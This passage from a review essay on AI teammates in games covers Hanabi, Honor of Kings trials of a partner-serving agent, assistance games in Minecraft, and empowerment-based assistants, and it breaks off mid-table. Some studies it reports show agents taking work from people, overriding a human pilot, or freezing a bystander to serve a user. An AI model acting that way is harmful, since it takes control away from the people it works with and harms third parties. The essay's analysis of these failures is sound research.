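These studies conflict partly because the score gaps between their agents differ in size. Suppose people's liking for an agent rises by 0.1 for every extra point of score and also depends on the agent's style. If one agent scores 20 points more than another, the score raises its liking by 2, which will usually decide which agent people choose. If it scores only 1 point more, the score adds 0.1, and almost any difference in style outweighs that. The same people would appear to care about the score in the first case but not in the second.

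This fits the Hanabi and Overcooked results. Siu and colleagues' first experiment in Hanabi compared two agents with similar scores, so people's preference depended on style, while the FCP agent in Overcooked scored clearly higher than its rivals. Both findings could therefore hold for the same person. As agents improve and their scores converge, style should matter more to the people who play with them.

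Style includes how easily a person can work out what the agent means. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how this affects people's play in Hanabi. For each card a person played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the hints' literal content and the visible cards. For example, if eight equally likely cards remain possible and three would fit, that chance is 5/8. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. A large gap suggests that the partner's choice of hints conveyed more than their literal content.

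When people played together, their cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the hints' literal meaning. With AI partners, the gap was 16.4 points. The AI games came from an older public dataset of 228 people and three agents. Two of the agents, Intentional and Full, choose hints by reasoning about what the person will take them to mean, while the third, Outer, doesn't. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had a 38% to 41% chance of failing if the hints were taken literally. With Outer, 34.4% of those cards failed, compared with 14.4% with the better of the other two agents.

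A person who plays with Outer therefore makes more than twice as many mistakes, at least partly because of how Outer gives hints. Two enthusiasts supplied more than half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the other agents also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared games that the same people played with different agents. The dataset doesn't show how much people liked each partner, but someone might understandably resent a partner that makes them look like a bad player, even when the final score is good.

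The chess players' interviews suggest that an unexplained move can quickly damage trust. One participant began to restrict the AI's choices after it lost a knight early on. Another became convinced that the AI was deliberately playing worse as the game went on. A third grew more confident because its moves kept matching what they had in mind. All of them had the same partner, which imitates human play. Resembling people on average was evidently not enough to make each move understandable to its human teammate.

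How much a partner leaves for the person to do matters more in some games than in others. In Hanabi the players take turns, and in hand-and-brain chess each makes half of every decision, so neither partner can take over and poor ratings must have other causes. A Capture the Flag player always controls their own character and has a large map to play on, even with a much stronger teammate. But in the virtual reality puzzle, the companion could push every stone itself, and people disliked it doing so.

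Games with a kitchen or a contested monster are closer to the puzzle, since one player can finish the job before the other gets to it. In such games an agent could be easy to understand and score very well, but the person might still have a poor time because there is nothing left for them to do.

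## Tests of the gain-trained agent in Honor of Kings

RLHG gives an agent an incentive to leave its human partner something to do. Gao and colleagues tested whether such agents help in practice, first in simulated matches with a human model and then in matches with 30 players. They measured wins and the partner's success at personal goals in both, and they asked the 30 players to rate their teammates. These tests are better evidence about agents' indifference to their partners' goals than the kitchen and Hanabi experiments, few of which recorded whether people achieved anything besides points.

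### The matches

In every match, four copies of one agent teamed up with one partner, either a person or JueWu-SL, the human model. Their opponents were always four Wukong agents and JueWu-SL. Each side had five randomly chosen heroes from a pool of more than 100.

With this choice of opponent, four Wukong agents playing with JueWu-SL face a team with the same make-up, so they should win about half the time. If another agent takes Wukong's place and the team wins less than half its games, that agent is worse than Wukong at winning with this partner.

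The simulation compared the agents Wukong, RLHG and HRE, which adds the human reward without the gain baseline. RLHG and HRE trained with the same human reward, shared settings and computing resources.

### Ten thousand simulated games

Each agent played 10,000 games with the human model. RLHG and HRE both significantly improved the human model's results on all four personal goals, and RLHG's improvement was larger on most of them.

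The two agents differed much more in how often they won. HRE won far fewer games than Wukong, while RLHG won slightly fewer. Gao and colleagues published these results as charts without exact figures, but with 10,000 games the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is only about one percentage point, so luck can't explain a large drop.

The researchers also measured how much of the game each agent spent following its partner, and HRE had the highest rate. When they watched it play, they found that it stayed with the human model for the entire game to increase the model's participation and highlights. On their conference poster, Gao and colleagues describe this agent as "losing autonomy", meaning its original ability to complete the task. An agent that constantly follows one teammate can't defend turrets or gather gold elsewhere.

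RLHG also followed its partner more than Wukong did. The researchers judged that most of this following was useful, but that was their impression from watching games. The follow rate doesn't distinguish an agent that helps in a fight from one that stands nearby.

RLHG and HRE have the same expected update for the same policy, yet they produced agents that play very differently. The limits on updates and the errors in the networks' predictions may matter a great deal. The difference may also be due to chance, because two training runs of the same method can produce different agents. Gao and colleagues report results over five random seeds (starting points for a program's random choices), but they don't say whether each seed was a separate training run or a separate batch of test games. They calculated the error bars over games, so the bars don't show how much a second training run might have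 changed the result. If HRE was trained only once, its constant following could be partly due to chance.

The simulated games were also easier for RLHG and HRE because both were tested with the same partner they had trained with. Carroll and colleagues avoided this in the kitchen experiments by testing with a separate stand-in, because an agent can learn the quirks of one partner. The simulated games show that RLHG reached its training targets with a familiar partner, but the trial with people is needed to test whether it can help an unfamiliar one.

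### Choosing how much to help

Gao and colleagues trained versions of RLHG with different values of α, the weight on the human part of the objective. As α increased, the human model achieved more of its personal goals and the team won less often. When α was too large, the team lost so many games that the human model's MVP score also fell, presumably because players on a losing team die more and get fewer kills. They chose α = 2 because it improved the personal goals considerably while reducing wins only slightly.

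This test helps separate indifference from misfit. Unlike Wukong, RLHG has a reward that includes the partner's goals and has practised with a human model. Practice alone might make it a better partner, but every version with a positive α had that practice, and the partner's results still improved as α rose. The change in the reward must therefore have contributed, at least with this partner.

An agent that practised with the human model but gave human goals no weight would show how much practice alone achieves. The chart includes an agent with α = 0, which the researchers describe as "training without enhancement". It isn't clear whether this agent practised with the human model or is the same agent as Wukong.

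The choice of α also weakens the comparison with HRE, which used the same value. Gao and colleagues don't report testing HRE with any other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHG wins 47% of its games at α = 2 and HRE wins 30%, but that HRE would also win 47% at α = 0.5. The useful comparison would then be between the two agents that win 47%, to see which does more for its partner. The published comparison shows only that HRE is worse at a setting chosen for RLHG, and HRE might do better at another.

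The researchers also varied ξ, the threshold that limits help to times when the team is doing well. When they raised it, the team won more often, but the human model did worse on its own goals.

Any rule that made the agent help less often would probably have produced the same two trends, even one that switched the help on and off at random. To show that being ahead is the right time to help, the researchers would have to compare their agent with one that helps at random moments for the same share of the match. They also don't say which threshold they used in the trial with people.

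### Thirty players

The 30 participants, recruited by the game's provider, were the same players who answered the survey of goals. Fifteen were from the top 1% of players and 15 from the top 30%, so even the weaker group were better than most players. All had played for more than three years, so none were beginners.

Each person played 20 matches with either Wukong or RLHG as teammates, chosen at random for each match, and wasn't told which. Because everyone played with both agents, differences in skill between people largely cancel out. Gao and colleagues left HRE out because its win rate was so low.

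They also slowed the agents' response time from the usual 193 milliseconds to 320 so that the agents would perform more like top human players. At full strength, Wukong is much better than those players. It won 40 of 42 games against professionals in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the agent. A full-speed Wukong might have taken more control of the game from its partner, so the trial may understate how unpleasant it can be to play with.

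The average results per match were as follows.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with RLHG | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With RLHG, both groups did better on all four personal goals but won less often. The weaker group's improvement means that RLHG's help carried over to people who play less well than its training partner.

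With RLHG, the weaker players also had better personal statistics on all four measures than the top players had with Wukong. Yet they won 30% of their matches, compared with 52% for the top players. Their statistics improved because their teammates played differently, and this didn't make them as effective as top players. Someone who values a high MVP score as proof of skill might value it less after learning how they got it.

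The top players won 18 percentage points more often with Wukong than the other group did, though both groups had the same four agents beside them. The person's play must have mattered a good deal to the result, at least when Wukong was slowed down. This weakens the complaint about dominance but doesn't rule it out, because a weaker player can lose a match by dying often while having little part in what goes well.

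### A possible loss of wins

The published percentages are consistent with each person playing ten matches with each agent, or 150 matches in each column of the table. If so, the top players won 78 matches with Wukong and 70 with RLHG, and the weaker players won 51 and 45.

Together, that is 129 wins in 300 matches with Wukong (43.0%) and 115 in 300 with RLHG (38.3%). The difference is 4.7 percentage points. Its standard error is

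√(0.430 × 0.570 / 300 + 0.383 × 0.617 / 300) ≈ 0.040

or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3 points in RLHG's favour to about 12.5 points against it. This calculation treats all 600 matches as independent, although each person played 20 of them, so it is only approximate.

The trial therefore can't establish that people win less often with RLHG than with Wukong, but it can't rule out a substantially lower win rate either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.7 points, the researchers would have needed about 1,700 matches with each agent instead of 300. A real difference is still likely, because RLHG also won slightly less often than Wukong in the much larger simulation.

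An agent that learns to serve its partner's goals does not always have to sacrifice task performance, though Gao and colleagues regard some loss as inevitable. In their coin example, the agent helps the person without giving up any task reward. Wukong had also never trained with human-like partners, so practice with one could in principle have raised the win rate. The large weight on the human reward better explains the drop in win rate, since the team won less as that weight, α, increased.

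If we take the averages at face value, RLHG gave players about 0.36 more highlights per match and lowered their win rate by 4.7 percentage points. That is nearly eight extra highlights for each win lost, along with the improvements in the other statistics. The ratio is very rough because the effect on wins is uncertain.

### How certain the personal gains are

Gao and colleagues report significant improvements on all four personal goals but don't describe the statistical test they used. They give standard deviations, but readers need to know whether these describe single matches or each player's average before using them as a rough check.

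The published standard deviation for highlights, 0.21, can't describe single matches. A player gets a whole number of highlights in a match, and a whole-number count that averages 0.53 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.50. The 0.21 probably describes the spread of the 15 players' averages.

If so, the improvements in MVP score, highlights and participation are convincing. In both groups they are more than three times their standard errors, even when we count each player only once and ignore that the same people played with both agents. The standard deviations for resources are much larger, at 2.7 to 2.9, so the increases of 0.98 and 0.82 are no larger than their standard errors.

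The increase in resources may still have been more than chance. Some players may collect far more than others with any teammates, and comparing each player's own matches with the two agents would remove that variation. Others could make that comparison only if Gao and colleagues published the results for individual players.

### What the players thought of their teammates

After each match, participants rated four things from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). The average ratings were as follows.

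| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Help with personal goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

RLHG leads by 1.13 to 1.61 points, and the two agents' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any row. According to the chart's caption, the intervals were calculated over games, but they seem to account for each person having given many ratings. For example, the top players rated their experience with RLHG 4.22 ± 0.30. An interval that wide from 150 separate ratings would require a standard deviation of about 1.87, but ratings between 1 and 5 that average 4.22 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.58. The researchers more likely used one average per player, which is the more cautious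 method.

For gaming experience and overall preference, a rating of 3 meant "close to teaming up with human teammates". The top players therefore found Wukong about as good as human teammates, and only the weaker players found it worse. For help with personal goals, a 3 meant that the agent neither helped nor hindered, and a 2 meant that it slightly hindered. The weaker players' average of 2.10 suggests that they felt Wukong slightly hindered them.

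This pattern fits the contested monster example, in which a win-maximising agent has more reason to take the monster from a weak player than from a strong one. The weaker players also lost more often, which might have lowered their ratings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they lost even more often with RLHG and still rated the experience at 4.01.

In hand-and-brain chess, people who won rated the same AI partner higher than people who didn't. In the Honor of Kings tests, the RLHG agent was rated higher despite winning slightly less often, so its higher ratings can't come from winning more. If winning also raises ratings in Honor of Kings, the comparison is slightly unfair to RLHG.

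Participants rated the RLHG agents well above the level for human teammates, but no human teammates took part, so participants were comparing the agents with their memories of other matches. Those matches were also very different, because human teammates usually want highlights and resources for themselves, while in the trial four agents helped one person.

### What players knew about the cost

Gao and colleagues conclude that the better gaming experience outweighs the lower win rate. The ratings support this in one sense, since people preferred RLHG overall after experiencing both its help and its results in matches.

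But the players can't have noticed a difference of 4.7 percentage points, which comes to about half a match over ten matches with each agent. Nobody told them which agent they were playing with, so they couldn't have kept a tally for each one. A player who knew they would lose one extra match in 21 with an agent might still choose it, but nobody in the trial was given that choice.

Participants received $5 for each match and another $2 if they won, and they were told to win as often as they could. These conditions encouraged them to care about winning, which makes their preference for RLHG more impressive. But RLHG's lower win rate would have cost them only about nine cents per match on average, and they played on accounts supplied for the test, so a defeat didn't lower their own rank. Players might be less willing to give up wins for highlights in an ordinary ranked match.

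### What players expected

Before the trial, every participant read that their agent teammates would "assist you in achieving your individual goals in the game". The tutorial also explained which goals the agents would support. These statements were true of RLHG but not of Wukong, which was not designed to support those goals.

This could have widened the gap in the ratings, because a player who expects help and gets none may judge a teammate more harshly than one who expected an ordinary match. The questionnaire probably strengthened the effect. One of its four questions was about how much the agent had helped with individual goals, and in the published list it comes before the questions about gaming experience and overall preference.

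Hiding the agents' names doesn't solve this problem. One kind of agent accompanies the player and gives up monsters and the other doesn't, so after a few matches participants could probably tell them apart and recognize the one that matched the description.

However, the instructions were the same for both agents, so they can't easily explain why players had higher MVP scores and more highlights with RLHG. The ratings agree with those results, but it is unclear how much of RLHG's lead of more than one point would remain if participants had read a neutral description, such as "you will play with different AI teammates". A repeat of the trial could test this by changing only one sentence of the instructions.

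### Two scenes and some comments

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference between the agents with two pairs of scenes from the test matches.

In the first pair, the player heads for the top lane. The Wukong agent ignores the player, who achieves nothing there, while the RLHG agent follows and helps the player achieve a highlight. The caption reads "First Defeat", probably the game's notice for the first kill of a match. If so, the human reward's highlight item leaves out something players enjoy, since it covers only double kills and better. The agent would still have received credit for the kill.

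The second pair includes the contest mentioned earlier, in which Wukong takes a jungle monster that the player wants. RLHG leaves the monster alone, and the player takes it.

In the top lane the agent has to act to help the player, while at the monster it only has to hold back. Holding back may be easier to learn, because the agent can do it without understanding what the player intends to do next. The researchers could use the match records to count how often each kind of help occurred and show how much of RLHG's benefit came from each, but they haven't published such counts.

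The RLHG paper uses the gain network's predictions to argue that the agent learned these behaviours from the gain. In both RLHG scenes, the predicted gain is positive and peaks when the player gets the highlight or the monster. The positive sign is weak evidence, because the network can't predict a negative gain whatever the agent does. The timing of the peak is more informative, because it shows that the network had learned to recognise moments that are good for the player, though not that the agent's behaviour depended on that recognition. HRE might also have left the monster to the player, since its reward valued the player's resources just as much.

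The players' comments match the ratings. A top player wrote that RLHG "frequently helps me do what I want to do" and called the feeling amazing. Another participant credited the agents with a higher MVP score, and a third felt the agents had considered the player's needs in advance and provided resources. In the two published comments about Wukong, players complained of being ignored and feeling isolated.

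These five remarks give a good idea of what participants liked and disliked, but they can't show how common each opinion was, because commenting was voluntary and the researchers chose which comments to publish. All three remarks about RLHG are favourable, and both about Wukong are critical. Over 600 matches, someone probably complained that an RLHG agent followed them too closely or gave up a winning position to help them, and such complaints would be useful for improving the method.

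### The missing third agent

The trial compared two agents that differed in several ways. RLHG had extra training, a human-like partner to practise with, a network that processed that partner's recent play, a reward for the partner's goals, and the gain baseline. Any of these could have contributed to its higher ratings.

HRE shares all of them except the baseline. The trial left out HRE, so its results can't show that people benefit from the baseline. HRE's low win rate was a reason not to test the version from the simulation, but the researchers could have trained HRE with a smaller α or used the threshold to make it help less often. If players had liked that agent as much as RLHG, designers could use the simpler method.

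The trial also did not include an agent with RLHG's practice and its network for reading the partner but with Wukong's reward. Testing such an agent could have separated the effects of misfit from those of indifference.

The simulated test of α suggests that the reward matters, but it is less clear that the reward explains the participants' ratings. Participants rated Wukong particularly low for reasonable behaviour. An agent can seem unreasonable because it takes things its partner wants, or because its partner doesn't understand what it is doing. RLHG raised the rating for reasonable behaviour by 1.57 points in the weaker group and 1.25 in the stronger one, about as much as it raised the rating for help with personal goals. Practice with a human-like partner could have produced part of the improvement in reasonable behaviour by making the agent's play easier to follow.

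### Replication and later work

The researchers worked at Tencent AI Lab and TiMi L1 Studio, both part of Tencent, which makes Honor of Kings and therefore has an interest in agents that players enjoy. An outside ethics committee reviewed the procedures for their treatment of participants but did not check the results. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published replication or follow-up of the trial.

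An independent team would find these tests difficult to repeat. Gao and colleagues needed authorisation to use Wukong and JueWu-SL, and separate permission from the game's provider to run the tests. Their project website links to their code, but another team would also need the computing power and the right to run modified agents in the game. That team would probably have to test the idea in a different game.

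The closest later experiment is in *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), which introduces a five-a-side fighting game for comparing learned agents. It also puts one person on a team with four agents, but it doesn't test RLHG. The person was the game's lead developer, who has played similar games for more than 20 years. The agents came from the team that had done best in the benchmark's first season.

The developer first controlled all five characters alone and beat the learned team in all three matches, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. One difference was the timing of Ultimates, a powerful ability that each character has. The developer used 89% of them within four time steps of a teammate's, compared with 57% for the learned team. Random timing would have produced about 60%, so the learned team apparently wasn't coordinating these attacks at all.

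The developer then took over the Mage and played alongside four of the learned agents against a different learned team. Their team won two of its three matches, with 45 kills and 36 deaths. Each result was within the range that the agents achieved without a person, yet, in the paper's words, "the partnership failed". The poor timing may be part of the reason, because a person who starts a joint attack and gets no support wastes their best ability.

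There were only three of these matches, and the one person who played in them had designed the game. They still show why the ratings from Honor of Kings are worth having despite their flaws, because anyone judging the mixed team by its results alone would have thought it was working normally.

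## Experiments with other ways of representing what a person wants

RLHG gives every player the same list of goals with the same weights. A player who would rather try out a new hero or explore the map still gets help with kills and jungle buffs. Researchers have tried several other ways of representing a person's goals, which differ in what the designer has to supply and how the agent learns what each person wants.

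| Approach | What the designer supplies | How the agent learns what this person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals (RLHG) | One list of goals and weights | It doesn't, because the list is the same for everyone |
| Inferred goals | A range of possible goals and a human model | From what the person does |
| Open goals | A way to measure how much the person can influence | It doesn't need to |
| Stated goals | Commands or settings to practise with | From the person's instructions |
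| Simulated feelings | Simulated players with personalities | From practice with those players |

### Goals the agent has to infer

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 as a "hidden-goal MDP", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the shared objective as

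J = E[R(s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴬ; θ) + γR(s₂, a₂ᴴ, a₂ᴬ; θ) + …]

Here aᴴ is the person's action, aᴬ is the assistant's, and θ describes the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the assistant sees only the state of the game and both players' past actions, and has to work out θ from those.

Unlike RLHG, which combines objectives, an assistance game has a single reward, the person's, so winning matters only as much as the person cares about it.

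An agent can infer what a person wants instead of using a fixed weight. Take the contested monster, which the agent secures with probability 0.95 and the person with probability 0.85. Suppose everyone values the team's getting the monster at 1, and some players value making the kill themselves at an additional 1. If p is the probability that this person wants the kill, taking the monster is worth 0.95 and leaving it is worth 0.85 + 0.85p, so the agent should leave it when p is above about 0.12.

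The threshold is the same as for the fixed weight w, but p changes with the person's behaviour. In an invented example, p starts at 0.5, players who want the kill walk towards the monster 90% of the time, and other players do so 20% of the time. If the person walks towards the monster, p rises to 0.82 and the agent leaves it alone. If the person walks away, p falls to 0.11 and the agent kills the monster.

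### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea in the building game Minecraft. A person and an assistant can both place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, but only the person sees a transparent blueprint of a house. Each correct change earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, whoever makes it. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

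The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, the method behind RLHG, and it built almost none of the house. The shared reward also depended on the human model's actions, so it was a noisy guide to what the assistant should do. Even a sensible guess about the next block often lost a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do little or nothing.

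One remedy was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This, together with an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, raised the share of the house it built to 7.2%. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself, the same danger as with last hits in Honor of Kings.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The AssistanceZero network makes four predictions from the game so far:

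- which action the assistant should take
- how much reward will follow
- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the person will do next.

Before each move in training, the program simulates possible continuations. It chooses an action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the person, and scores the result by averaging over the possible houses. If the network gives an 80% chance that a gap in the wall needs stone, placing stone has an expected immediate reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

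When paired with a model of a human player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the partner's building actions from about 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so the advantage doesn't come from searching during the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to improve their model of the human player. They recorded 18 games played by five people. A model that only imitated these players made small errors that accumulated, and after ten minutes it had finished 41% of a house, compared with 80% for people. Models that only maximised reward had finished nearly all of it by then. A model that combined imitation with search reached 75%, and the researchers used it to train the assistant for their study with people.

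Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

In the fourth condition, participants built alone. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero, although the test was one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others of the same kind.

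### What inference leaves out

The researchers assigned the houses, so the experiment shows that an assistant can infer a plan someone has been given. A person's own wishes may be harder to infer because they are often vague at first and may change. In the model, θ stays the same for the whole game, and an assistant trained only on fixed goals has not been trained for someone who starts a cottage and then decides on a tower.

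The assistant also has no reason to leave any of the building to the person. A correct block earns the same point whoever places it, just as the team gets the same reward whoever takes the coin. The assistant holds back because it is uncertain about the plan. Once it can predict the whole roof, the reward encourages it to build all of it. Better inference could therefore make the assistant more dominant, even though the two players share a goal.

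Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer human actions as a success. That makes sense if the person just wants the house, but having less to do could make the game worse for someone who enjoys building. In the virtual reality puzzle, players had their worst experience with the companion that did all the work. A designer could let θ include the wish to build the roof oneself, but the assistant would learn to recognise that wish only if the human model behaved like someone who had it.

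### Practice partners with private tastes

Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, puts varied goals into the practice partners and leaves the agent's own reward unchanged. Training in *Overcooked* has four steps:

1. The researchers list game events, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. The weighted sum is a partner's private reward.
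2. Two agents train together. One maximises the private reward and the other maximises the game's ordinary reward.
3. The program keeps the partners whose behaviour differs most and drops near-duplicates. The researchers add other partners trained on the ordinary reward, which make up half of the final group of 36.
4. A new agent practises with the whole group and earns only the ordinary reward.

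This procedure keeps the agent's reward the same but adds the practice with tomato cooks that the FCP agent lacked, so it tests whether the reward or the lack of practice caused the failure in the tomato kitchen. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent scored 277.9, while three agents whose training partners had no private tastes scored between 15.6 and 23.3. Most of the failure therefore came from lack of practice.

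Sixty volunteers, split into five groups with one kitchen each, then played with the agents. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they assisted. HSP ranked highest by a clear margin. Next, the volunteers tried to score as many points as possible. In the tomato kitchen, only the HSP agent ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, on average 1.41 times per game. It also put the wrong ingredient into such a pot about half as often as the others. With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the other agents.

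Free play let the volunteers follow their own tastes, which few of the earlier kitchen experiments did. But helping with tomato soup also raises the team's score, because a finished tomato soup earns points and a soup with the wrong mixture earns nothing. The ordinary reward already favoured going along with the person. It wouldn't favour leaving the contested monster to the person, and an HSP agent would still take it, because HSP helps an agent coordinate with its partner without making it value the partner's goals.

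The paper proves that, for any fixed human policy, some private reward can account for it. This result is weak because a private reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good for the partner and so satisfies the statement. The proof also can't show that a particular list of events covers what real players care about. The designer still has to choose that list, and a preference it doesn't capture, such as wanting to keep the kitchen tidy, will appear among the practice partners only by accident.

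### Leaving the goal open

Another possibility is to help without finding out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train an assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much the person's actions can influence what happens next. For a state s, it is

ℰ(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the results of actions are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

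Suppose a person on a grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. In the middle of an open grid they can reach five squares in one step, so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner they can reach three, which gives about 1.6 bits. If heavy blocks fill both squares next to the corner, the person can only stay put, and their empowerment is 0. Removing one of the blocks raises it to 1 bit.

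Opening more doors doesn't always give a person more empowerment. In an illustration by Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person, and two lead to the same place. Opening the small door doesn't increase the person's empowerment, and neither does opening the second door to the same place.

In the coin example, an empowerment-maximising agent would have a reason to let the person past the obstacle even if it didn't know they wanted the coin. Du and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot could either carry a person through a blocked hallway or clear a path and let them walk. Their method favours clearing the path, which is one answer to the objection that help can remove the challenge.

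One experiment tested the method on a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. Other assistants inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
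| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Considers every square a possible goal | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stopped and waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there. This is a serious weakness of any method that learns only from behaviour, because an assistant's mistake can prevent the actions that would have corrected it.

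The person was slower with the empowerment assistant, taking 4.8 steps on average from the centre, compared with 2.57 with the assistant that inferred the goal from a correct list. The empowerment assistant leaves the goal open, so it has to keep several paths clear, whereas an assistant that has identified the goal can clear the direct path.

### Twenty people and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues also tested empowerment with people, in the Lunar Lander game that Simmons and colleagues later adapted for two players. The person and a "copilot" program controlled the same spacecraft and had to land it between two flags, but the copilot couldn't see where the flags were. Calculating empowerment exactly would have taken too long, so the program estimated it by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied.

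This copilot's reward included the person's goal of landing, but not where they wanted to land. It combined a reward for successful landing with a small weight on the empowerment measure. The comparison copilot had the same landing reward without the empowerment measure.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot, and half of them started with the empowerment copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot's actions made parts of the task easier, rating this statement 6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55 for the other copilot.

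The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. Their average agreement that they had enough control was 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Judging by some comments, this may be because the copilot steadied and slowed the lander but left people with less control over the side thrusters, even though the program's measure of their influence had risen.

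The weight on empowerment also needed tuning. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the person and hovered, because a lander in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground. Finishing something means giving up options, so an assistant rewarded for keeping options open for their own sake will get in the way. The same problem would arise in a match, where destroying the enemy base leaves no other options.

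Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in larger environments, so other researchers have looked for ways to estimate it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues proposed one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Like Du and colleagues' method, theirs lets an agent assist people without modelling their goals.

### When help for one person costs another

Even with a good approximation of empowerment, someone must choose whose empowerment the agent should increase. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied simulated grids with a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander with their own goal. The assistant's reward doesn't include the bystander.

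The researchers measured the bystander's total empowerment over an episode, first with an assistant that acted at random and then with the trained one. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They generated 100 small layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained each type in two ways. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

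| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the clearest result, shown in the last row, an assistant that served the user's inferred goal froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

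The figures near 50% are harder to interpret. Under the paper's definition, any decrease counts as disempowerment, however small. If the researchers applied this literally, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would still appear to disempower them in about half the layouts by chance. The results also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the trained assistant never moved the box that trapped them. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free them by accident. It would not have counted if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing.

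Yang and colleagues also prove when such harm must occur. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user at the bystander's expense η more times than the random one does, with later actions counted for less. Each costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else the assistant does gives the bystander back at most ε. The bystander loses influence overall whenever

ηδ > ε

For instance, ten extra actions that each take 0.2 bits from the bystander remove 2 bits in total. If the assistant's other actions give back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that the harm depends not only on the layout but also on how often the assistant uses its opportunities to favour the user, which training can change.

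### Whose goals count in a team

In a team game, the bystander may be a teammate. An agent that clears the jungle for one player, or focuses on that player in every fight, leaves less for the others. If the agent serves only one player, inferring that player's goals or trying to empower them does not prevent this, and better inference may make it worse.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 further layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But across the 106, the user reached their own goals significantly less often.

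A sum can also be unfair in a less obvious way. Suppose an agent can spend a match helping either of two human teammates, Ana and Ben. Helping only Ana would give her three extra highlights, while helping only Ben would give him two.

| How the agent divides its time | Ana's extra highlights | Ben's extra highlights | Total |
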